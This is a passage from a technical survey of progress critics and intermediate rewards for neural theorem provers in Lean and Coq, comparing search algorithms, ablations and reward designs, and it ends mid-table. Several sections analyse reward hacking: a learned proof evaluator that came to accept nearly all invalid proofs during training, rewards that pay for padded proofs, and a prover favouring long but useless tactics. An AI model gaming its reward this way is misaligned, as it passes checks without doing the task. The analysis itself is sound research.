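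There is no agreed measure that would catch this. Wu and colleagues trained their critic on pairs of states. They report that they "do not have a stable metric to measure critic models", and say this made it hard to improve the critic from round to round. The critic's scores also have no fixed zero, so nobody can check their calibration as they stand.

Even a test that looks close to the real task can be misleading. In *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, Choudhary (2026) trained two kinds of model to predict, in compressed form, the proof state that a tactic would produce. In the held-out test, each model had to pick the true next state from among 16 others from the same theorem. Choudhary then used each model to rank the states in a search by how well they matched its predictions, and compared both with an untrained copy.

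| Model | Right on the held-out test | Theorems solved, of 987 |
|---|---|---|
| First trained model (JEPA) | 50.2% | 282.3 |
| Second trained model (InfoNCE) | 31.6% | 289.7 |
| Untrained | 7.1% | 303.7 |

The figures, averaged over three runs, are in exactly the reverse order. Following the tactic model's probabilities alone solved 308. This is weaker evidence against progress critics than it looks, because these models learned what a tactic does, not whether it helps. Choudhary also notes that the experiment doesn't show whether the models failed because they had the wrong objective or because the search reached unfamiliar states.

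The most direct evidence on how optimisation affects good held-out accuracy comes from models that judge whole proofs. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained evaluators to predict whether Lean would accept a finished proof, since running Lean on every attempt is slow. They chose an evaluator that combines two language models and was right on 87.8% of 68,932 held-out proof attempts. They then used it to train a prover with GRPO, taking Lean's verdict for the roughly 43% of attempts Lean checked in time and the evaluator's prediction for the rest.

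Between training steps 25 and 250, the evaluator's accuracy on the prover's attempts fell from 87.9% to 81.7%. The share of invalid proofs that it accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%, mostly in the first half of training. The prover's score on miniF2F with one attempt per problem still rose from 53.8% to 62.2%, almost the same as with Lean's verdicts alone.

Weaker evaluators fared much worse. By step 250, one accepted 74.1% of invalid proofs and the other 99.6%, which Milikic and colleagues consider consistent with reward hacking. Both were lenient to begin with, as their accuracy on the held-out attempts implies that they could have accepted up to 42% and 70% of the invalid ones. But they ranked attempts well, scoring the valid one higher about 91% and 86% of the time when given one valid and one invalid attempt. A developer who looked only at those ranking figures would have had little reason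 to expect the second evaluator to accept almost every invalid proof.

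## Experiments with critics that rank states during search

In a search experiment, the critic has to score every state the prover reaches when it attempts a theorem, including dead ends. Held-out tests leave out most of these states. Researchers can then count how many theorems the prover proves. Most published experiments find that a critic raises the share of theorems proved, often by several percentage points. But some of the best step-by-step provers have not used a critic, and in a few experiments critics misdirected the search.

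### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet extended. The version that Li and colleagues use repeats four steps:

1. Take the state with the highest score off the list.
2. Sample several tactics for that state from the policy.
3. Run the tactics in Lean and discard any that cause an error.
4. Add the new states to the list, leaving out any whose text matches an earlier state.

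The search ends when a tactic leaves no open goals or when the budget runs out.

Without a critic, developers usually take the score from the policy's own probabilities. If the policy gave probabilities p₁, …, p_L to the L tactics that led to a state, the score is

log p₁ + … + log p_L.

The sum of the tactics' log-probabilities ranks a state by how likely the policy was to take that route, and does not account for what is left to prove. It also penalises depth, because every tactic adds a negative number. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the penalty by dividing the sum by L^α, where L is the number of tactics and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose one state is reached by a single tactic of probability 0.3, and another by four tactics of probability 0.7 each. Their sums are −1.20 and −1.43, so the search extends the shallow state first. With α = 0.5, the deeper state's score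 becomes −0.71 while the shallow state's stays at −1.20, so the search extends the deeper state first.

A critic adds information about the state itself, but a best-first search that ranks states by the critic alone can get stuck. If the critic predicts two remaining steps for a dead end and for every state below it, but six for the branch that leads to a proof, the search will stay in the dead end for as long as the policy can produce new states there.

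A* search, which Sanchez-Stern and colleagues prefer, ranks states by the steps already taken plus the predicted steps remaining. If both branches start one tactic from the root, the good branch has a total of 7 and a dead-end state at depth d has d + 2. The search therefore leaves the dead end after expanding every state there down to depth 4. That takes 15 expansions if each state has two successors, but 585 if each has eight. On CoqGym, a benchmark drawn from open-source Coq projects, A* proved 148 (6%) more theorems than best-first search with the same critic. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues suspect that A* avoids proofs that move far from the original goal.

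### Monte Carlo tree search

Li and colleagues point out that best-first search extends each state only once and is exposed to "any bias and misjudgment" in the critic. They therefore also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a state several times and spreads its visits more widely. A standard round of this search selects a state, extends it, simulates a continuation, and updates the records of the states above it. Li and colleagues replace the simulation with the critic's score.

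To select a state, the search favours the highest value of

critic's score + c √(2 ln(N_parent / N)),

where N is the number of visits to the state, N_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks for states the search keeps visiting and grows for their neglected siblings.

In the earlier example, the critic wrongly scored a bare `False` at 0.8 and the state after induction at 0.4. With c = 0.5, after three visits to `False` and one to the induction state, `False` has a total of 0.8 + 0.38 = 1.18 and the induction state has 0.4 + 0.83 = 1.23, so the search visits the induction state next. The search recovers even if the critic's scores never change, although it still returns to `False` occasionally.

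The number of tactics that the search may try at a state also grows with the largest gap between the critic's score for that state and its score for any descendant. A state whose descendants all score about the same as it does gets few further tries.

### Adding a critic to the same prover

The table compares each prover with and without a critic's ranking to show what the critic contributed. All the results are far below current records.

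| System and benchmark | Without the critic | With the critic | How the comparison works |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver, miniF2F | 59.4% | 65.9% | The critic guides half of the searches |
| HunyuanProver v16, miniF2F | 64.75% | 68.44% | Predicted distance replaces tactic probability |
| LeanProgress with ReProver, Mathlib | 41.4% | 45.2% | The critic's prediction has a weight of 0.2 |
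| MPS-Prover, miniF2F | 67.2% | 72.5% | Random choice replaces the critic |
| QEDCartographer against Proverbot9001, CoqGym | 19.8% | 21.4% | The search algorithm changes too |

Wu and colleagues give the most detail on how the benefit depends on the budget. A pass is one independent search for a proof, and a theorem counts as solved if any pass succeeds.

| Passes | Tactic probabilities only | Critic guides half the passes |
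|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

Xin and colleagues estimate that running a critic doubles the number of model calls, so 16 passes with the critic guiding half of them would take about as much compute as 24 ordinary passes. On this benchmark, those 16 passes still solved more theorems than 256 ordinary ones.

Part of the gain could come from combining two kinds of search that fail on different theorems. Wu and colleagues don't report a miniF2F run in which the critic guides every pass, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the critic itself. On the validation problems, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points with four passes, but 4.5 points with 256.

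In Li and colleagues' comparison, version 16 of HunyuanProver solved nine more of the 244 problems with the distance critic than without it. Version 14 solved 162 problems using tree search with the critic that predicts success, compared with 160 using best-first search with the distance critic. Because they changed both the search and the critic, they could not tell which made the difference, and a gap of two problems may be due to chance.

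### How far to trust the critic's ranking

George and colleagues describe their gain as 3.8%. It is a gain of 3.8 percentage points, or about 9% more theorems. They mix the critic's prediction with the policy's log-probability P:

C = αN + (1 − α)P, where N = −2 × (predicted steps) / (maximum steps).

N lies between −2 and 0, so with the default α = 0.2, the critic can shift one state relative to another by at most 0.4. That can overturn a log-probability gap of up to 0.5, so the critic mostly affects the order of states whose log-probabilities are close.

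| Weight on the critic (α) | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

When the prover ranked states by the critic's predictions alone, it solved less than half as many theorems as it did with no critic. This is probably because the critic learned only from successful proofs, which contain no dead ends. The policy's probabilities provide some of the missing information about bad steps, because a policy trained on proofs often gives a bad tactic a low probability.

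Sanchez-Stern and colleagues got the opposite result in Coq. On CompCert, a verified C compiler, best-first search proved 22% more theorems when it ranked states by the critic alone than when it used tactic probabilities. They also tested a greedy search, which always takes the top-ranked tactic and never backtracks, on 3,743 goals that a perfect critic could have finished with the available tactics. The search finished 97.6% of them using the critic's rankings and 92.8% using the tactic predictor's.

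Sanchez-Stern and colleagues' critic differs in two ways that could explain this. Its training data included some dead ends, and it chooses among only the handful of tactics that the predictor ranks as most likely. This filtering leaves fewer strange states for the critic to overrate. The provers and benchmarks differ too, so neither explanation is certain.

The comparison with Proverbot9001, an earlier Coq prover, isolates the critic's effect less well, because Proverbot9001 searches depth-first, following one line of proof as far as it can before backing up. With the same step limit, QEDCartographer proved 271 theorems that Proverbot9001 missed and missed 87 that Proverbot9001 proved. Some of QEDCartographer's advantage is probably due to its A* search rather than the critic.

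### Do critics find deeper proofs?

Wu and colleagues found that proofs from critic-guided search averaged 4.44 steps, compared with 1.66 for ordinary best-first search. They measured this on their large collection of machine-translated statements, not on miniF2F. They interpreted the longer proofs as a sign of deeper reasoning, but they don't say that the two averages cover the same theorems. Critic-guided search may have solved harder theorems, or it may have taken longer routes to easy ones.

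There is some evidence that a critic can either lengthen or shorten proofs. Li and colleagues found more long proofs with their distance critic, but the critic also led to extra steps on some of the easiest theorems. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues compared only theorems that both of their provers solved, and the critic-guided proofs averaged 5.86 tactics against 7.88 for the other prover. Their A* search counts steps already taken, which discourages detours, so the search algorithm may matter as much as the critic.

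### Provers that search without a critic

BFS-Prover has no critic and ranks states only by its policy's probabilities, adjusted for length. Xin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy through ten rounds of expert iteration, starting from about 900,000 statements without proofs. With 2,048 passes, BFS-Prover solved 70.83% of the miniF2F test problems, more than either InternLM2.5-StepProver or HunyuanProver had solved with critics. Combining searches with several values of the length-adjustment parameter α raised this to 72.95%.

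The policies and training data were different, so a critic might still have helped BFS-Prover. But the result shows that a better policy can make up for the lack of a critic. It also weakens the case that long proofs need one, because BFS-Prover's proofs averaged 10.2 tactics in a sample from an early round and 16.7 in a later sample.

Xin and colleagues also trained the policy on pairs of tactics from the same state, one that led to a proof and one that caused a Lean error. This raised the score only slightly, from 70.38% to 70.83%. Such pairs can't teach a policy to avoid `exfalso` in the wrong place, because Lean accepts it without an error. The policy has to learn this indirectly, by imitating proofs that work.

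The next version, BFS-Prover-V2, scored much higher, still without a critic. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search…*, report 95.08% on miniF2F and 41.4% on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. A general-purpose language model first proposes a series of lemmas. Several copies of the prover then search for their proofs, and each proved lemma becomes a hypothesis for the later ones. This planning partly replaces a critic, because it breaks the problem up until each search is short enough to manage with tactic probabilities alone.

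By 2026 some of the strongest provers did not search over tactics. Jain and colleagues compare LEVER with an agent from NearAI that works through a theorem in one long conversation with Lean. In its published run, that agent solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems. On 80 of the harder problems, with a limit of $3 each, LEVER solved 96.3% and the agent solved 80.0%.

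LEVER searches over ways of breaking a theorem into lemmas, and a language model writes the Lean proofs. Jain and colleagues attribute most of its savings to the shorter conversations that come from handling each lemma separately. LEVER can also reject a plan before starting on it, based on the estimated cost of each lemma, but it rarely does. So search can still be worthwhile in 2026, but these results provide little evidence about critics that score individual proof states.

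### Why the top-ranked state is usually overrated

A critic can be right on average and still overrate the states a search selects. Write each score as

score = true quality + error.

Suppose 32 states are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The state with the highest score is then the one with the largest error, and the critic overrates it by about 2.07 standard deviations on average. This average is 1.42 with 8 states and 3.24 with 1,000.

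Ranking is worthwhile because real states differ in quality. Suppose quality and the critic's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 32 scores is then about 2.93 above average, of which half, 1.46, comes from the state's quality and the rest from the critic's error. If the errors are twice as large, the selected state is still 0.93 better than average, but the critic overrates it by about 3.7.

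This may be why noisy critics help in so many of these experiments. The search uses the scores only to choose states, so an exaggerated score does no harm if the chosen state is still better than the one it would otherwise have picked. When George and colleagues increased the number of sampled tactics from 8 to 32 and then 128, the share of theorems solved rose from 42.9% to 45.2% and 47.2%. At least with a low weight on the critic, the benefit of more options outweighed the harm from any extra overestimation.

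The calculation assumes that a critic's errors are independent, which is unlikely. A critic that overrates one `False` goal will probably overrate others, including most of the states below it. The search then repeatedly picks the same kind of bad state, and extra samples may only supply more of them.

### MPS-Prover's failures and rules

Liang and colleagues designed MPS-Prover around mistakes of this kind. They describe three ways in which step-by-step provers commonly fail:

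- **Repeating favoured tactics.** The critic scores states highly after broadly useful tactics such as `have`, `aesop` and `simp_all`, which are common in its training data. The search then tries similar steps repeatedly and stalls.
- **Oversimplifying the conditions.** A tactic discards information that the proof needs, and the new state is unprovable.
- **Simplifying to no effect.** The policy applies a powerful simplifier that changes nothing useful or makes the next step harder to find.

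Liang and colleagues give proof by contradiction as an example of a risky tactic. In Lean, `by_contra` replaces the goal with `False` but adds the negation of the old goal as a hypothesis, so it can't by itself make a provable state unprovable. The state can become unprovable if a later tactic weakens or deletes that hypothesis, or if the policy instead uses `exfalso`, which doesn't add one.

MPS-Prover keeps up to four states at each round and samples eight tactics for each, giving up to 32 new states. The critic then picks the state with the smallest predicted distance from a finished proof. Three hand-written rules each pick one more:

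- The tactic rule picks the state whose last tactic has the highest score in a fixed table. `induction` and `by_contra` get 6, `simp_all` gets 3 and `norm_num` gets 1.
- The case rule picks the state whose text contains the word "case" the fewest times.
- The length rule picks the state with the shortest text.

If two of them pick the same state, the search keeps it once. It drops unpicked states for the rest of that pass, so a bad ranking does more harm than in ordinary best-first search, where the alternatives stay on the list.

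The case and length rules rely on the kind of surface features described earlier, so both can favor a dead end. For example, the policy might propose `exfalso`, `cases n` and `induction n` at the start of `0 + n = n`. The length rule picks the unprovable `False` left by `exfalso` because it has the shortest text. The case rule picks it too, because the other two tactics create labelled cases. But the tactic rule picks the state from `induction n`, since the table gives 6 to `induction` and a default of 3 to the others, so the search keeps this good state along with the dead end.

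Liang and colleagues measured each part's contribution by replacing it with random choice while keeping the budget equal to 64 passes of the full system.

| Version | Solved, of 244 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 177 |
| Without the filter on training data | 176 |
| Random choice in place of the tactic rule | 174 |
| Random choice in place of the case rule | 173 |
| Random choice in place of the length rule | 172 |
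| Random choice in place of the critic | 164 |

The critic matters most by a wide margin. Without it, the system needed 64 passes to solve 164 problems, while the full system solved 165 in a single pass. The three rules add much less. Replacing any one of them with a random pick reduced the number of problems solved by three to five, or at most about two percentage points. Xin and colleagues saw BFS-Prover's results vary by three or four points between repeated searches, so differences this small may be partly luck. Random picks also add variety, so the ablation measures only how much better each rule is than choosing at random.

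Comparing the four-way search with a critic-only search is the better test of the rules as a group. With about the same budget, one pass of the four-way search solved 165 problems and four critic-only passes solved 162. The gap widened at larger budgets. On problems that both searches solved, the critic-only proofs were longer and repeated the same tactics more often. This is fairly direct evidence for the first failure pattern, in which a critic keeps a search on favoured tactics. Liang and colleagues give an example of the unprovable states but don't count them, so how often a critic picks one is unclear.

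### When every unexplored goal looks perfect

LEVER shows more clearly how overrating can affect a search, although the bad estimate was set by hand. Jain and colleagues wanted to save money and to find proofs that stay close to the subject of the statement. A proof's "topical impurity" is the number of times it uses a library theorem from outside that subject. A proof may use none, so at first they estimated the impurity of every open goal as zero.

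Jain and colleagues found that in LEVER, drawing a new plan always beat keeping the current one, and that the search graphs "grew huge". Suppose the finished parts of the current plan contain five outside references. A new plan has only open goals, so its estimated impurity is zero, and the search switches to it. Once the prover starts work on the new plan, outside references appear there too, and another new plan looks better.

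The researchers fixed the problem by setting the estimate for every open goal to 4, a fairly low value among the goals they had measured. With a strong enough weight on impurity, LEVER then reduced impurity by 42% compared with the NearAI agent's proofs.

A learned critic that overrated every unfamiliar state could cause the same behaviour, since the search would keep moving to new states. But some optimism is harmless and may even be useful. When LEVER searches for short proofs, Jain and colleagues multiply its length estimates by 0.2 so that it keeps looking for shorter ones. Its cost estimates are also too low, by a factor of 1.53 on average, yet it solved more problems than the NearAI agent for less money. A search can work with estimates that are too favourable, as long as they still let it choose a plan and complete it.

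### Why a bad reward does more damage than a bad ranking

A bad ranking wastes search time but leaves the policy unchanged. Most search time is wasted anyway. Wu and colleagues spent only about 1.5% of their computing time on statements that their prover proved or disproved.

Ranking also limits how often the search chooses a bad tactic, because keeping the best of n samples makes any tactic at most n times as likely as it was under the policy. For example, suppose the policy proposes a bad tactic once in 10,000 samples, and the critic always ranks the resulting state first. A search that samples 32 tactics and keeps the best will choose the bad one only when it is among the 32, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

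If the critic's score is the reward, this limit does not apply. Each time the policy samples the tactic, the update can raise the tactic's probability, which leads to more samples and more updates. Over many rounds, a tactic that appeared once in 10,000 samples could come to appear in nearly every proof.

A large search will probably still sample a rare harmful tactic. With 600 expansions of 32 samples each, the chance of sampling it at least once is about 85%. But the search can return to other branches, and some algorithms learn from the failure. When an attempt at a goal fails, LEVER raises its estimate of how much effort that goal will take, which makes the search less likely to try it again.

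Most of these provers use expert iteration, so a critic that only ranks states still influences the policy's training. The critic affects which proofs the search finds, and the policy then trains on those proofs. Branches that never finish stay out of the training data because they produce no proof, but useless steps get in if they lie on the path to one. A critic that favours `simp_all` could therefore fill the data with proofs that call it unnecessarily, and the next policy would propose it more often. In systems that train both models together, such as HyperTree Proof Search and REAP, the critic also learns from the searches it guides.

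Developers already clean their training data to prevent some redundant steps. Liang and colleagues removed about 5% of their training steps because the tactics had not meaningfully advanced the proof. Wu and colleagues searched again for shorter proofs of theorems whose first proofs contained many irrelevant steps. For BFS-Prover-V2, Xin and colleagues periodically solve old problems again with the latest policy and retrain on the cleaner proofs. BFS-Prover-V2 has no critic, so a biased critic can't be the only source of redundant steps.

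## Training runs that pay provers for intermediate progress

A limited search of preprints found no training run in formal proving that adds a progress critic's score to the prover's reward. A direct experiment would do this and compare the states the prover reaches and the theorems it proves with those from outcome-only training. George and colleagues list this experiment as future work for LeanProgress, their step-counting critic. Milikic and colleagues trained a prover on a learned model's evaluations, but their model evaluates finished proofs.

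In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Minsu Kim and Se-Young Yun explain that they did not compare their method with a learned critic because they knew of no dataset of step-by-step labels for Lean. But several of the critics described earlier get their labels automatically from finished proofs or searches, so the comparison looks feasible.

The closest evidence comes from provers whose intermediate rewards are based on hand-written rules or the proof assistant's feedback. Readers can work out the flaws in such a reward from its formula, but it is harder to tell whether a prover learned to exploit them, because most of the papers report little besides solve rates.

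### The case against hand-made rewards

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues chose not to use intermediate rewards in QEDCartographer. They write that shaping can keep a model from learning the intended behaviour, "often causing the model to repeatedly trigger the added rewards". They cite two papers from the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm's, with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, and Ng, Harada and Russell's, which proved the shaping theorem. That theorem also provides a safe way to shape rewards, so the second paper supports a warning against careless shaping more than a case against all shaping.

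QEDCartographer's example from theorem proving is TacticZero, a prover for HOL4. The paper argues that TacticZero's hand-tuned rewards can leave a prover stuck in a locally optimal policy, but it doesn't report seeing this happen. No version of QEDCartographer was trained with shaping either, so the objection is untested. It is still reasonable, because a prover could easily collect some of the rewards described below.

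QEDCartographer avoids the problem by dividing the work between two models. The tactic predictor learns only from human proofs, while reinforcement learning trains the critic, which ranks states. Training therefore never pushes the tactic predictor towards states the critic overrates. This means QEDCartographer's good search results don't show how a prover would behave if trained with the critic's score as its reward.

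### Rewards for opening and closing goals

Wu, Norrish and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, trained a prover from scratch, without human proofs. It had 50 steps for each theorem and received these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proves a theorem that it has proved at an above-average rate | 5 |
| Proves any other theorem | 15 |
| Runs out of steps | −5 |
| Produces new subgoals | 0.1 |
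| Solves a subgoal | 0.2 |
| Any other step | −0.1 |

The penalty of 5 is there to discourage the prover from collecting small rewards through "irrelevant progress" that never leads to a proof. Suppose the prover could spend all 50 steps splitting off an easy case and then proving it. It would collect 25 × 0.3 = 7.5, more than the 5 for proving an easy theorem. The penalty reduces this to 2.5, so finishing a proof pays better. (These totals ignore TacticZero's small discount.)

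But every failed attempt receives the same penalty, so on a theorem that the prover never proves, the penalty doesn't discourage irrelevant progress. An attempt that achieves nothing gets −10, and the attempt full of pointless cases still scores much higher. Wu, Norrish and colleagues note that repeating one tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing and receives −0.1. This rules out the simplest loop, though perhaps not one that alternates between tactics.

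The trained prover solved 132 of 268 test theorems, compared with 112 for three established automated provers combined. Its successful searches took 11.7 steps on average, well below the 50 allowed. The paper doesn't describe what the prover did on the other 136 theorems, where irrelevant progress would be most likely. It also doesn't include a run without the small rewards, so we can't tell whether they helped.

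TacticZero learns a score for how easy each goal is, much like a critic. It uses the score to choose which unfinished branch to work on, not as a reward.

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, removed the outcome reward altogether. They started from ReProver, the Lean prover that George and colleagues also used, and rewarded each tactic by its immediate effect on the number of open goals. If an accepted tactic takes the number from g to g′, its reward is

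2 ln(1 + e^((g − g′)/2)).

A tactic that closes one goal gets a reward of 1.95, one that leaves the number of goals unchanged gets 1.39, and one that adds a goal gets 0.95. A rejected tactic gets 0. At the start of `0 + n = n`, `exfalso` would therefore get 1.39 and `induction n` only 0.95.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight or nine tactics proposed for the same state. If Lean rejects half of them, `induction` still scores above the group's average. But if Lean accepts them all and the others leave the number of goals unchanged, `induction` scores lowest, and the update makes it less likely. As the prover gets better at avoiding errors, this reward increasingly discourages it from splitting a goal.

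The share of theorems proved still rose slightly, from 52.76% to 53.21%, and the share of proposed tactics that Lean accepted rose much more, from 40.8% to 51.0%. The new prover, LeanListener, also found proofs faster and usually with fewer steps. It missed only one of the theorems that ReProver had proved in a single step, but more of those that had needed several. This could be because the reward undervalues preparatory steps, or because longer proofs are harder. Rajaee and colleagues suggest looking more than one step ahead.

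The training states came from human proofs, and after scoring the prover's proposed tactics for one state, the software moved on to the next state in the human proof. The prover never continued from a state it had reached itself, so it could not loop or drift towards unfamiliar states during training. It could still learn bad habits in choosing single steps, but the paper doesn't report how often it used tactics such as `exfalso` or `induction` before and after training.

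Proved lemmas are a more reliable sign of progress than a change in the number of goals. *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) introduces a training algorithm that encourages a model to break a theorem into lemmas. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* (2025) reports that proving theorems through lemmas can get reinforcement learning past a plateau. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, which removes the danger of rewarding an unprovable goal. But a prover could still earn credit for trivial or irrelevant lemmas if the reward did not depend on the main theorem.

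*Granularity in Reward Shaping for Automated Theorem Proving Without Prior Knowledge* (Sena, 2025), a small student project, compared two intermediate rewards. Sena trained a small network to prove two theorems, `x + y = y + x` and `0 + n = n`, in a simulation of Lean with 18 tactics. One reward gave 2 points for each correct step and 10 for a complete proof. The other gave more for critical steps and deducted points as time passed.

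The more detailed reward led to faster learning and worked better when the prover was allowed few steps. With more steps allowed, the simpler reward did about as well and sometimes better. A step counted as correct only if it followed a proof chosen in advance, so the prover could not earn either reward for a dead end. The project also had no run that rewarded only the outcome. Its results are evidence about how detailed a reliable reward should be, but they don't show whether a prover would exploit an unreliable one.

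### Bonuses for successful proofs only

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* is a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes whole proofs and revises them using Lean's error messages. Its developers tested three additions to a plain reward for success or failure. One is the goal-count bonus described earlier, which rewards a tactic in proportion to the fraction of open goals it eliminates. The other two depend on the number of tactics in the proof and on the power a fixed table assigns to those tactics. A failed proof receives none of the three. The developers trained the same starting model with each version of the reward and allowed 32 attempts at each miniF2F problem.

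| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With the tactic count | 69.2% |
| With the power of the tactics | 68.0% |
| With the goal-count bonus | 67.2% |

The goal-count version solved about three fewer of the 244 problems than the version rewarded only on success or failure. The difference is too small to show that the bonus did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

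Rewarding intermediate progress had little opportunity to help in this experiment because sparse rewards were not much of a problem. The developers chose training problems that the model already solved in one eighth to one half of its attempts, and their algorithm skips any group of attempts that all fail.

A success-only bonus can still reward padding. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* defines the goal-count bonus for a single tactic but doesn't specify whether to sum or average the bonuses within a proof. The choice matters for these three proofs of `0 + n = n`, the last of which includes ten rounds of the useless case split described earlier.

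| Proof | Bonuses added up | Bonuses averaged |
|---|---|---|
| `omega` alone | 1 | 1 |
| Induction, four tactics | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Induction with ten useless splits | 6.5 | 0.27 |

Suppose the bonuses are summed, success earns another 1, and failure earns 0. In a group with one failure and these three proofs, the average reward is 3. The two shorter proofs score below that, at 2 and 2.5, so the update would make both less likely even though they are correct. Averaging the bonuses removes the incentive to pad, but it heavily favours `omega` over induction.

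The tactic-count reward raises a similar question, because the paper describes shorter proofs as better but its formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, so longer proofs would earn more. The write-up may be missing a minus sign. Proof lengths would show whether training favored longer proofs, but the paper reports only solve rates for these comparisons. Lean still accepts a padded proof, so a model could learn to pad its proofs while its solve rate stayed the same or rose.

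### Rewards for steps that Lean accepts

Kim and Yun give credit for individual tactics without using a critic or counting goals. Their model writes four complete proofs of a theorem, and Lean reports whether each one passes and where it finds errors. Every tactic in a passing proof scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and each tactic from that error onwards scores −0.1. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. The reasoning is that everything after an error builds on a broken proof, so later tactics deserve no credit even if Lean reports no errors in them.

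They subtract the group's success rate from each score, add the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof, and apply the result to the tactic's first token, which usually determines which tactic the model uses. The table gives the combined signal under these rules.

| Tactic | One of four proofs passes | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| In a passing proof | +2.48 | – |
| Before the first error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
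| From the first error onwards | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| In an attempt that exceeds the time limit | −0.83 | 0 |

No part of a failed proof gets a positive signal, so the model can't build up reward by adding legal steps to a dead end. It has a slight incentive to make a failing proof slow to check, because an attempt that exceeds the time limit scores 0 while ordinary failures get small penalties. Kim and Yun tested limits from 5 to 30 seconds, but they compared solve rates and proof lengths, not how many attempts timed out.

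They trained two provers. These are the results for STP-Lean, with 32 and 64 attempts per problem.

| Training reward | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Outcome only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Outcome and tactic scores, same penalty throughout a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
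| Outcome and tactic scores, smaller penalty before the first error | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

The full method matched or beat outcome-only training in all four comparisons. With the other prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, it beat outcome-only training in all four, by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. These gains are modest, and repeated evaluations of the same setup varied by up to one percentage point.

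The version in the third row of the table applies the same penalty throughout a failed proof, so a tactic's score depends only on whether the whole proof passed. Yet this version accounts for most or all of the improvement on miniF2F, so much of the benefit there may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Distinguishing legal steps from errors seems to help more on ProofNet, where it adds about one percentage point, but that is only about two of the 186 test problems.

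One of the paper's own examples illustrates why a legal step isn't necessarily progress. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers that satisfy

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b.

The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which can't prove a statement about an unknown function at every integer. Lean reported an error at `omega`, so that step received the larger penalty. The substitutions and simplifications received the smaller one, although the plan had little chance of working from the start. A misguided `exfalso` would get the same smaller penalty as a useful induction step whose proof fails later.

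Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the scores of the tactics after it, which would penalize a bad plan for some of the failures it led to. Trained this way, STP-Lean solved 57.5% of the miniF2F problems with 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% for the full method. They found this version unstable and suggest that it would need a value function (a critic) to reduce the noise.

Average proof length stayed stable during training, so the gains didn't come from padding. The paper also tracked the outcome and tactic rewards separately, which would show if the model was improving its tactic scores while proving fewer theorems. It did not measure how often the model wrote legal steps that didn't advance the proof, and these could have become more common even if the solve rate rose slightly.

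A second experiment by Rajaee and colleagues comes closest to showing an intermediate signal improving while the prover proves fewer theorems. Before they rewarded changes in the number of goals, they trained ReProver on pairs of tactics for the same state, one that Lean accepted and one that it rejected. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the accepted tactic more likely relative to the rejected one. When they drew fresh pairs from the prover throughout training, the share of accepted tactics rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the share of theorems proved fell from 52.8% to 50.9%. With two other ways of choosing the pairs, the share of theorems proved also fell, to 50.3% and 50.9%.

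Pairs collected in advance from the original prover worked much worse. The accepted share fell to between 35% and 38%, and the prover solved at most 36% of the theorems. Those runs failed even at their own training objective, so they aren't examples of exploitation.

Rajaee and colleagues suspect that longer tactics happened to be accepted more often in the training pairs, so the prover learned to write long tactics whether or not they were useful. The average length of its tactics rose from 22 tokens to 27 with fresh pairs and to more than 110 with the older ones. The drop in theorems proved also fits Sanchez-Stern and colleagues' warning that a prover punished for errors might settle on safe tactics that achieve nothing. Testing that explanation would require counting how many of the newly accepted tactics brought a proof closer to completion.

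## Systems that train prover and critic together

Several systems retrain the critic on their own searches while the prover learns from the proofs those searches find. A frozen critic keeps making the same mistakes, whereas a retrained one can learn that certain kinds of states don't lead to proofs. It can do so only if its training data includes the failed parts of the search, which some of the best-known systems leave out.

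As far as published accounts show, the provers in this section all learn by imitating completed proofs, and none receives the critic's score as a reward. A critic's mistakes can therefore affect these provers mainly by changing which proofs the search finds.

### How a critic's mistake can shrink or grow

Joint training repeats a loop:

1. Training changes the prover, so it proposes different tactics. It might start using `exfalso` more often because several recent proofs contained it.
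2. The new tactics lead to states unlike those in the critic's training data, such as a `False` goal whose hypotheses look contradictory but aren't.
3. The critic scores some of these states too highly.
4. The search visits those states more often than others. If the critic's score were also a reward, the prover would become more likely to return to them.
5. The software turns the search into training data for both models, and the loop starts again.

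Whether the mistake survives depends on the data from the last step.

| What the new data contain | Effect on the critic's score for an unprovable `False` |
|---|---|
| The goal, with a label of 0 because every tactic failed | Lowers it |
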